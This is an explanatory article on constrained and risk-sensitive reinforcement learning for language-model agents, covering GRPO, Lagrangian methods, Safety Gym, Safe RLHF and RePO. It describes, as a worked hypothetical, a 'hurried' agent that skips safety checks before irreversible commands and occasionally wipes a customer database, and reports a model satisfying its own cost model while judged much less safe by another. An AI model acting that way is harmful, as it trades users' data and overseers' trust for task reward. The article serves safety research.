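# Constrained and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for language-model agents

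## The problem: long episodes, rare harms and average reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Standard reinforcement learning aims for the highest average score. Constrained reinforcement learning also maximises the average score, but caps a second quantity, such as damage done along the way. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives bad outcomes more weight than they have in a plain average. Both variants were developed before large language models, largely on simulated robots and other control problems.

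Language-model agents are a new application for these methods. An agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) whose output can operate tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning and mostly reward them for completing tasks. An agent that deletes the wrong database once in ten thousand tasks therefore gets almost the same average reward as one that never does.

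### Policies, episodes and the policy gradient

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model with its current weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the last action, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the main methods for language models back to one objective, the expected return J(θ) = E[R(τ)]. Here θ stands for the weights, τ for an episode and R(τ) for its return, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability.

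No algorithm can list every possible episode, so it samples some and estimates from them which way to move the weights. The estimate rests on the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in weight space that makes this action more likely. For every action in a sampled episode, the update pushes the weights towards repeating that action, scaled by the return of the episode. The weights have no influence on how a website or a file system responds, so the terms for the environment's behaviour drop out of the derivation. Training therefore needs samples from the environment but no model of it. As a result, an event missing from the samples has no effect on the update.

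Scaling the update for every action by the return of the whole episode is crude, because an action cannot influence rewards that came before it, and a return of 0.9 means little without knowing what is normal for the task. Most methods replace the return with the advantage, which is the expected return after taking a particular action minus the policy's average return from the same situation. A positive advantage means the action was better than usual. The two most common methods differ in how they estimate the advantage.

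Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the expected future reward from a given point in an episode, and the gap between this estimate and what then happens gives an advantage for each action. PPO also limits the size of each update by removing the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. For a language model, an action is a single token (a word or a piece of one) and the situation is all the text so far. The critic then has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles the memory needed, and Shen and colleagues add that it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or all-or-nothing.

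Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, did away with the critic. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per task than other methods, because each attempt is scored only by comparison with the others in its group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 or 16 attempts per group as the convention.

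Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the other fails and earns 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each success receives an advantage of +0.38 and the failure −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the group contributes no update. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight, using the solve rates of some 215,000 mathematics problems.

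Dividing by σ hides how severe a rare harm is. Suppose seven attempts receive a reward of 1, while the eighth causes a disaster and receives −100. The eighth attempt's advantage is −2.65, the same as for an ordinary failure, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the two rewards. A reward of −1,000,000 would give the same advantage. Shen and colleagues observe that this step removes the scale of the reward. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, would give the disastrous attempt an advantage of about −88.

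### Rewards for the outcome

In agent training, the reward often arrives once, at the end of the episode, because a program can check the final result. Search-R1, which trains models to use a search engine, compares the final answer with the known one, and SWE-RL, which trains models to repair software, measures how closely the agent's patch resembles the correct patch. Nobody has to label the steps in between, of which there may be hundreds, and several routes may lead to the same result. Some methods do give rewards each turn, for example for information gained, but these rewards measure progress towards the goal.

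*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), which trains a 35-billion-parameter agent, gives a reason not to give successful attempts step-level scores. Its training combines a reward for complete task success with a process reward, which a language model assigns using rubrics. It uses the process reward only to rank failed attempts by how close they came to success. A successful attempt already satisfies all the rubrics, so scoring its process as well would count the same thing twice. This reasoning holds as long as the rubrics cover everything that matters, but a successful attempt that causes a harm no rubric mentions still gets full reward.

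Evaluation has the same gap. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) points out that widely used agent benchmarks, including ToolBench, GAIA and TheAgentCompany, count a run as a success if it reaches the goal, whatever the method. An agent that skips a safety check loses nothing on these benchmarks, and may gain if the check would have used up steps.

### Small risks over many steps

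Small risks per action add up over a long episode. If each action has an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n × p while that product is small. A one-in-a-million chance per action becomes about one in 10,000 over 100 actions and one in 2,000 over 500. A company whose agents ran a million episodes of 100 actions each day would expect around a hundred disasters a day.

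The calculation assumes that the last action is no riskier than the first, but there is reason to doubt this. Jiang and Tang took TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips under a budget and other rules, and extended its episodes to more than 50 steps, compared with the 10 or 20 typical of standard benchmarks. In a second variant, they made the tools return occasional errors. Both changes lowered the share of constraints that the agents met, and the share fell more for explicit user requirements, such as the budget, than for commonsense ones. Neither result proves that the risk per step increased, because a constant risk per step also produces more violations over a longer episode, and tool errors lengthen episodes by forcing retries.

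*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) identifies a more specific failure, in which an agent resumes a task and stops following a safety constraint from earlier in the episode, with no attacker involved. Its benchmark has 412 test instances across six areas of tool use. Where this failure occurs, the risk per action rises as the episode goes on, so n × p is too low if p is taken from short episodes.

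### A careful agent and a hurried agent

A made-up example shows how a harm this rare affects average reward. Two agents administer computer systems. The careful agent checks what each irreversible command will change before running it. The checks use up steps, so it leaves some tasks unfinished and earns 0.80 per episode, but it never causes a disaster. The hurried agent skips the checks and earns 0.90 per episode, but in one episode in 10,000 it causes a disaster, such as wiping a customer's live database. That is the rate for episodes of 100 actions when each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster.

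Suppose the designers set a penalty of 100 for a disaster, a hundred times the reward for a finished task. The penalty lowers the hurried agent's average by 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01, to 0.89. That is still well above the other agent's 0.80, so training for the highest average moves the policy towards the hurried agent's behaviour, even with no fault in the algorithm or the reward signal. If the two agents' average task rewards differed by less than 0.01, the same penalty would make the other agent's average higher.

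In practice, even the 0.01 is missing from most updates. For training purposes, a harm is rare if most training batches contain no instance of it. Suppose a policy behaves like the careful agent in half of its attempts and like the hurried agent in the other half, with a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. In a large group without a disaster, the mean reward is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.36. Hurried attempts then have an average normalized advantage of +0.14, and careful ones −0.14. Each such update makes hurried behaviour a little more common, and nothing in the batch counteracts this. When a disaster does occur, GRPO's division by the standard deviation shrinks its effect to about that of an ordinary failure that is the only one in its group.

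### From simulated robots to language-model agents

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning had worked on the conflict between completing a task and avoiding harm for years before anyone trained a language-model agent, but under much easier conditions. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, a representative set of simulated environments. Its robots have few controls, with two each for the simple Point and Car robots and twelve for the four-legged Doggo. They must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles. At every step, the simulator reports a cost separately from the task reward. The cost is 1 if the robot did something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

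Robots trained there without regard to safety took tens to hundreds of unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, and Ray and colleagues set their constrained methods a limit of 25 on average. One training batch for the Point robot held 30 episodes, so it could easily contain a thousand unsafe steps. A full run took 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and ten times as many for Doggo. This much trial and error is practical in a simulator, which can restore a broken vase. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that attempts by real robots use up time, equipment and human supervision, and that a failure can do lasting damage.

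A limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 allows one in 40. The hurried agent causes a disaster once in a million actions, which is 25,000 times rarer.

Language-model agents also differ in their actions, which are strings of tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. A delete command that is routine in a test folder may be ruinous in a live system. No simulator reports whether harm occurred, so a person or another model has to judge, and either may miss it. Episodes are also slow, because the agent has to wait for the environment to respond to each tool call. The time per update therefore grows with the length of the episode and the size of the group, and Shen and colleagues add that usage quotas on outside services make it hard to run attempts in parallel. Some developers have gone back to simulation for this reason. ZeroSearch, for instance, uses a language model to simulate the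 search engine.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* raised the prospect of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues concluded, more soberly, that standard methods learning only from fresh experience, without a model of the environment or a store of past episodes, must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them. This does little harm when the event is breaking a simulated vase. But if a harm occurs once in 10,000 expensive episodes, the agent may never encounter it in training and so never learn to avoid it.

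### Four views

There are four views on how training should treat rare harm, given these difficulties. The first is that training should treat harm as a cost separate from the task reward and limit its expected amount. A Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight on the cost that rises when the policy exceeds the limit, enforces this. The second is that training should subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a monitor records a harmful action, and otherwise stay the same. The third is that training should use the average over the worst episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), instead of the average over all episodes. The fourth is that no objective can teach an agent about a harm that never occurs in its training data, so developers must first make rare harms appear there.

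## First view: limit the expected cost of harm

Supporters of the first view propose recording harm as a cost separate from the task reward and limiting its average. They argue that it is easier for a designer to name an acceptable rate of harm than to say how many finished tasks one harm is worth.

### A rate of harm or a price for it

OpenAI illustrated the argument with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training and never changes it. If trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

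Ray and colleagues found two problems with a fixed penalty. First, no formula gives the penalty that will produce a desired level of safety, so the designer cannot check the choice before training. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy can allow a great deal of harm during training. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, add that tuning penalty weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

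With a penalty of 100 per disaster, the hurried agent still scored higher than the careful agent. The hurried agent earns 0.10 more per episode and causes only one disaster in 10,000 episodes, so the penalty has to exceed 1,000 for the careful agent to score higher. If a faster model widened the gap in task reward to 0.20, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000, even though a wiped database would be no worse than before. A limit on the rate of disasters could stay the same.

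Ray and colleagues also argued for limits because safety requirements usually have a point beyond which a lower cost brings no useful gain. A limit specifies that point, unlike a weighted sum of objectives. They also conjectured that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do would make safety rules easier to learn and to transfer. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a factory robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next.

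Critics reply that this only moves the problem from the reward to the cost, because a designer who can write a faulty reward can also write a faulty cost. Ray and colleagues answered that developers can learn costs from human judgements just as they learn rewards, which Safe RLHF later did for language models. This partly answers the objection, but a limit still covers only the harms that the cost records, so an agent can cause other harms without exceeding it.

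### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of the next situation, which depend only on the current situation and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds one or more costs and a limit on each. With a single cost, the problem is:

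maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the average total task reward per episode under the policy π, C(π) is the average total cost, and d is the cost limit. Many papers discount later rewards and costs, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step that passes. Ray and colleagues used undiscounted totals.

Linear programming can solve a CMDP exactly if there are finitely many situations and actions and the probabilities are known, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. The unknowns are the visit frequencies, or how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. The best policy may have to choose actions at random, because a mixture of behaviours can have an expected cost equal to the limit even when no single behaviour does.

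The two agents provide an example. Suppose their owner accepts one disaster per 100,000 episodes, so d = 0.00001, and each disaster has a cost of 1. The hurried agent's average cost is 0.0001, ten times the limit, and the careful agent's is 0. A policy that acts hurriedly in a share q of its episodes and carefully in the rest has:

J = 0.80 + 0.10 × q

C = 0.0001 × q

The limit allows q to be at most 0.1. The best permitted policy therefore acts hurriedly 10% of the time and earns 0.81. At a million episodes a day, it causes about ten disasters, compared with a hundred for the hurried agent.

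This policy uses its whole allowance because a CMDP gives no credit for staying below the limit, so a designer who sets a limit should expect the trained policy to reach it. Giving no credit is reasonable where a lower cost brings no further gain, but that is doubtful for wiped databases. If the owner would give up 100,000 finished tasks to prevent one disaster, the extra 0.01 in task reward comes with expected harm equivalent to losing 1.0 in task reward, and the owner would be better off with the careful agent.

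### The Lagrangian and the multiplier

The policy gradient raises a single number, so an algorithm that uses it needs some way to express a limit within that number. The usual way is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, the term λ × d is the same for every policy. Maximising L is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step, where r is the task reward and c the cost. Each unit of cost lowers the reward by λ.

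To see how this enforces the limit, suppose we choose the λ that minimizes L for each policy. If a policy exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. If it stays within the limit, the minimum of L is J(π). The policy with the highest minimum is therefore the best permitted policy.

Training approximates this by adjusting the policy and the multiplier in turn:

1. The current policy runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm records task reward and cost separately.
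2. The algorithm estimates one advantage for the reward and another for the cost, usually with a critic for each, and subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage.
3. It updates the policy using this combined advantage, with a standard method such as PPO.
4. It updates the multiplier by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d)), where C is now the average cost per episode in the batch and η is a step size.

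With the Safety Gym limit of 25, a batch that averages 60 unsafe steps per episode raises λ by 35η, and a batch that averages 15 lowers it by 10η. (When harm is so rare that most batches contain none, the multiplier mostly falls, and a later section takes up that problem.)

In the example, the hurried agent's penalised reward is 0.90 − 0.0001 × λ and the careful agent's is 0.80. The two are equal when λ = 1,000.

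### Why the multiplier can find the right answer

The alternating updates instead address the dual problem. They look for the policy with the highest L for each λ, and then for the λ that makes this highest value as small as possible. This minimum is never below the reward of the best permitted policy, but it can be above it, and the difference is called the duality gap. If the gap is large, tuning λ may lead to a policy far from the best permitted one.

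The duality gap is zero for many convex problems. A CMDP is not convex in the policy, but Paternain and colleagues proved that its duality gap is also zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

Their proof mixes policies. For any two policies and any proportion, there is a third policy whose visit frequencies blend theirs in that proportion. Reward and cost are weighted sums of visit frequencies, so the third policy's reward and cost blend theirs in the same proportion. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, meaning its curve never dips below a straight line between two of its points. An established theorem in convex analysis then implies that the gap is zero.

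This holds in the example. Below λ = 1,000 the hurried agent has the highest L, which is 0.90 − 0.00009 × λ. Above 1,000 the careful agent has the highest, 0.80 + 0.00001 × λ. The higher of the two lines reaches its minimum of 0.81 at λ = 1,000, and the best permitted policy also earns 0.81. Slater's condition holds because the careful agent causes no disasters. It would fail if the owner set the limit at zero, since no policy can have a cost below zero. The theorem would then not apply, and the update rule could never lower the multiplier.

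The theorem covers all possible policies, but training searches only those that a given neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that this restriction matters little if the network is flexible enough. If it can imitate any policy to within an error ε in every situation, its visit frequencies differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 100ε, and it grows as γ approaches 1, which is the relevant case for long episodes.

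*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multiplier. The example suggests some caution, because no value of λ singles out the policy that is hurried 10% of the time. At λ = 1,000, every mixture of the two agents has the same penalised reward, including the purely hurried one, which exceeds the limit tenfold. At 999 the hurried agent alone is best, and at 1,001 the careful agent alone is best. Kushwaha and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may be a mixture of policies when several tie for the best.

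Because of the tie, any limit between zero and one disaster per 10,000 episodes gives the same multiplier, λ = 1,000. This is the number of finished tasks the careful agent gives up for each disaster it avoids, and it doesn't measure how bad the owner thinks a disaster is.

A remaining question is whether training reaches the solution. Paternain and colleagues find that the alternating updates converge under mild conditions, although they describe the result as optimal in one place and only locally optimal in another. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that such proofs rely on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

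### Two algorithms on Safety Gym

In 2017 Joshua Achiam and co-authors proposed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method meant to respect the limit at every update. It builds on a bound on how much the expected returns of two similar policies can differ. CPO keeps each update close to the current policy, where the bound is informative, and solves for the best update that should keep the cost within the limit. It computes the penalty from scratch each time, whereas PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with the four steps above, carries its multiplier over from one batch to the next.

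Ray and colleagues compared these methods on the 18 Safety Gym environments that contain hazards. They also tested trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older method related to PPO that restricts the size of updates more strictly, with and without a multiplier. The table gives their results relative to unconstrained PPO. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy exceeded the limit, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

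| Method | Task reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about two-fifths of the excess cost. The simpler Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. These results contradicted the 2017 paper, and Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO, which they thought mattered more in these harder environments. Their comparison also has weaknesses, because they tuned the settings by hand, ran each method three times per environment, and left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO experiments had used.

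The averages also hide complete failures. With the four-legged Doggo robot, unconstrained PPO learned to walk and complete tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian roughly met the limit but earned a relative reward of 0.00. The constrained methods did better with the simpler Point robot, where TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of the reward.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

A Lagrangian method that ends training within its cost limit may have exceeded it many times along the way. Stooke and colleagues traced this to the update rule in step 4, which makes λ a running sum of past excesses, a scheme engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so the penalty is heaviest when the cost returns to the limit, and it pushes the cost well below. λ then falls until the cost rises back to the limit, where λ is at its lowest. As a result, the cost and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle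 apart.

These are the equations of a weight on a spring. Whether the swings die out depends on a damping term, which comes from the curvature of the reward and cost functions and which the standard update does not strengthen. In the running example, a policy that fully adapted to every change in λ would never settle, because it would always be hurried when λ was below 1,000 and always careful when λ was above. It might act hurriedly 10% of the time over training as a whole, but the policy that the developers saved at the end would be either always hurried or always careful.

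Stooke and colleagues borrowed their remedy from industrial controllers, which combine proportional, integral and derivative (PID) terms:

λ = K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_P × (current excess) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

The designer chooses the constants K_I, K_P and K_D. The K_P term makes the penalty respond at once to the present excess and adds damping. The K_D term responds early when the cost is rising. In a Doggo environment with a cost limit of 200, this method removed most of the oscillation and greatly reduced violations. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time.

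Others have found less benefit. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID method and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues object in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the PID method adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better than the plain update.

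A more recent repair changes how the algorithm calculates λ. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for λ jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the average cost passes the limit. Their method, structural dual adaptation (SDLA), replaces the jump with a gradual response. After each batch it solves a small optimisation problem for λ, with no step size to tune. Between zero and a preset maximum, the solution satisfies:

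λ = β × (c + m − d)

Here c is the average cost in the batch, and β is a constant that controls how strongly λ responds. The term m is another average cost over the same episodes, with more weight on those with the highest reward after the penalty. Adding m lets the penalty begin before the average cost reaches the limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would begin at half the limit.

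On HASARD, a set of first-person, video-game-like tasks, SDLA was the only method to keep its average cost within the limit in all 18 settings. The results for the other methods came from archived runs. On two simulated walking robots, SDLA's cost was above the limit in 6.7% and 13.0% of updates, compared with 38.7% and 41.7% for PPO-Lagrangian. SDLA's multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, which suggests that a fast response mattered more than a steady multiplier.

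The theory behind SDLA covers less than these experiments do. Its convergence proof applies to policies small enough to write out as a table, and reaching the exact optimum requires choosing β from the optimal multiplier, which is not known in advance. Yu and colleagues also capped λ at 10, so the costs in the example with a multiplier of 1,000 would have to be rescaled first.

Another approach is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the instability comes from inaccurate cost estimates early in training, which distort both the policy and the multiplier. The squared penalty smooths the objective near the limit, and the paper proves that it leaves the best policy unchanged once the multiplier has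 its optimal value.

### An average over episodes

Even with a perfectly steady multiplier, the CMDP limits only the average cost over all episodes, so a policy can meet the limit despite a few very bad episodes if most are harmless. *Saute RL* reports results on a Safety Gym task in which the Car robot drives to a goal. During training, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of about 17 per episode, but the cost was 51 or more in the worst tenth of episodes. For the same algorithm with no constraint, the figures were about 20 and 52.

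*Saute RL* shows the policy how much of its cost allowance remains in the current episode, so the policy can stop taking risks when the allowance runs out. The policy's average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost. The method helps with costs that accumulate, such as time spent in a hazard zone, but it helps less with a disaster that uses up the whole allowance in a single action.

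A limit on an episode's total cost also doesn't control when in the episode harm occurs. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent can break a safety rule at particular steps and still keep its total below the limit. Some researchers therefore require safety in every situation, which in principle needs a separate multiplier for each one. Using a single multiplier for all situations tends to make the policy too cautious where there is little danger and leave it unsafe where there is a lot.

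In practice, a neural network has to supply these multipliers, and raising the penalty for one hazard also raises it for similar but safe situations. As the policy changes, the network may also lose penalties that are still needed. Zhang and colleagues use the squared penalty and train the network towards calculated target values. They report safer and steadier results than earlier methods on simulated control tasks.

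A policy can therefore meet an average limit while exposing some customers to much more risk than others. The best permitted policy acts hurriedly in 10% of episodes, and these could be all the episodes from one line of business that supplies a tenth of the tasks. Those customers would face a risk of one disaster in 10,000 episodes, ten times the limit, and the policy would still comply.

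## Safe RLHF: a separate cost model for language models

No simulator can measure whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so limiting harm first requires another way to do so. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) measured harm with human judgements, then used a Lagrange multiplier to limit it while training a language model. To their knowledge, this was the first work to combine safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

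RLHF trains a language model on qualities that no program can check. People compare two answers to the same prompt, developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover every quality, even when some conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised reply is more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. Annotators who have to pick one must decide for themselves how much each quality counts.

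### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference. Annotators still disagreed on about a third of the separate judgements, which limits how accurate any model trained on them can be.

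The helpfulness rankings train the reward model R. It assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only differences matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction. That is good enough for raising an average, but a limit needs a fixed zero. The cost model C therefore learns from the safe and unsafe labels as well as from the rankings. For each pair of answers, training minimises:

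−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ × C(y₂))

Here y₁ is the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The ranking term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the other. The two label terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so the sign of the cost shows whether an answer is classified as safe or unsafe. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds of training got the sign right for 85% to 96% of answers and ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly.

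Under this formula, σ(C) is the predicted probability that an annotator would call the answer unsafe, so a cost of 2 means 88% and a cost of 5 means 99.3%. The size of the cost therefore measures how sure annotators would be that an answer is harmful, not how much damage it would do. The rankings add some information about severity, but only between answers to the same prompt, and a gap of 5 already means that annotators are predicted to agree on the order 99.3% of the time. Nothing in the training would make the cost of wiping a database a thousand times that of sending a rude email.

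### The limit and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limited the average cost to d instead, which makes the task a CMDP with the cost model's score as the cost. (The paper uses d for a safety margin with the opposite sign, but here d is still the cost limit.) They set the limit at 0 in the first round and lowered it to −3 in the other two, so that the average answer had to be clearly on the safe side.

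Training used PPO, with separate advantages for reward and cost. Both models score only complete answers, so the reward and the cost arrive on the last token, and every earlier token gets zero from both. As is usual in RLHF, a small penalty also discourages the policy from drifting far from the model it started as. The policy then learns from a combined advantage:

(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

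Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add up to one. At λ = 1, reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 9, cost has 90% of the weight. The division keeps the updates from growing as the multiplier rises, but a large multiplier then leaves little weight on the reward. The multiplier of 1,000 from the example of the careful and hurried agents would leave task reward with a weight of about 0.001.

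To estimate the current cost, Dai and colleagues kept a moving average C̄ of the cost model's outputs, which is steadier than the average of a single batch. After each update, the multiplier changes by the rule:

λ ← λ × exp(α × λ × (C̄ − d))

The constant α is a step size, set to 0.01 in the first round. If the average cost is 5 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises by 5%, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.5%. A multiplier that has shrunk during a long harmless stretch therefore recovers slowly when harm appears.

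### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that followed instructions but often gave harmful answers. In each round, the latest model wrote new answers, annotators judged them, and the team trained new reward and cost models before running the constrained training. The model soon handled most of the original safety prompts, so from the second round researchers tried to provoke harmful answers themselves and added the prompts that succeeded.

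On the evaluation prompts, annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the model after the third round. In direct comparisons by human judges, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means judges would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

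Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with several alternatives in the first round. Ordinary RLHF, which used one overall preference for the same answers, made the model notably more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Harmlessness also improved much less when the cost came from a plain safety classifier, without the rankings. Safe RLHF also did better than training with seven fixed weights on the cost, a comparison that a later section examines.

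Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, tested the published Safe RLHF model that started from Alpaca. Dai and colleagues' cost model classed 90.58% of its answers as safe, but GPT-4 classed 51.16% as safe. The prompts account for some of the gap, because GPT-4 mostly judged answers to a different set, on which Alpaca also did worse. Still, the result suggests that a model can satisfy its cost model and be much less safe on other prompts or according to another judge.

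The method has nevertheless held up well against methods that need less compute. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) compared Beaver-v3 with half a dozen newer methods, including its own, and none of them beat Beaver-v3 on the test prompts that accompany the Safe RLHF data. Beaver-v3 did not lead on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Both comparisons used Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models as judges, which may favour a model trained with similar ones.

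### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

In Safe RLHF, safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. This could not happen in Safety Gym, where the cost was 0 or 1 at each step. For example, if a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation.

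The same problem appeared in training. The starting model's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under a limit on average cost did not make it safer, but training the same starting model with a limit on the cost of every answer reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Safety compensation leaves even more room for rare harm. If an agent's ordinary episodes had an average cost of −1, one disaster in every 10,000 episodes could have a cost of 9,000 and the overall average would still be below zero.

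Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). A safe answer then has a cost of zero, however safe it is. Because this rectified cost is never negative, its average can be zero only if every answer is safe, so a limit of zero on the average amounts to a limit on each answer. In each batch, the algorithm:

1. separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones, using the cost model;
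2. trains on the safe answers for reward alone;
3. trains on the unsafe answers with the combined advantage from Safe RLHF, including the division by 1 + λ;
4. raises λ in proportion to the average rectified cost, up to a preset maximum.

λ never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that it is no longer a true Lagrange multiplier, because Slater's condition fails, as it does for a limit of zero disasters. Once λ reaches its maximum, RePO is in effect a fixed penalty on unsafe answers. One useful consequence for rare harm is that λ does not decay while harm is absent. On the other hand, a batch with no unsafe answers trains the policy on reward alone.

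The table shows results for two starting models. SACPO, another method that limits average cost, trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. In the table, "Helpfulness" is the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
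| | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
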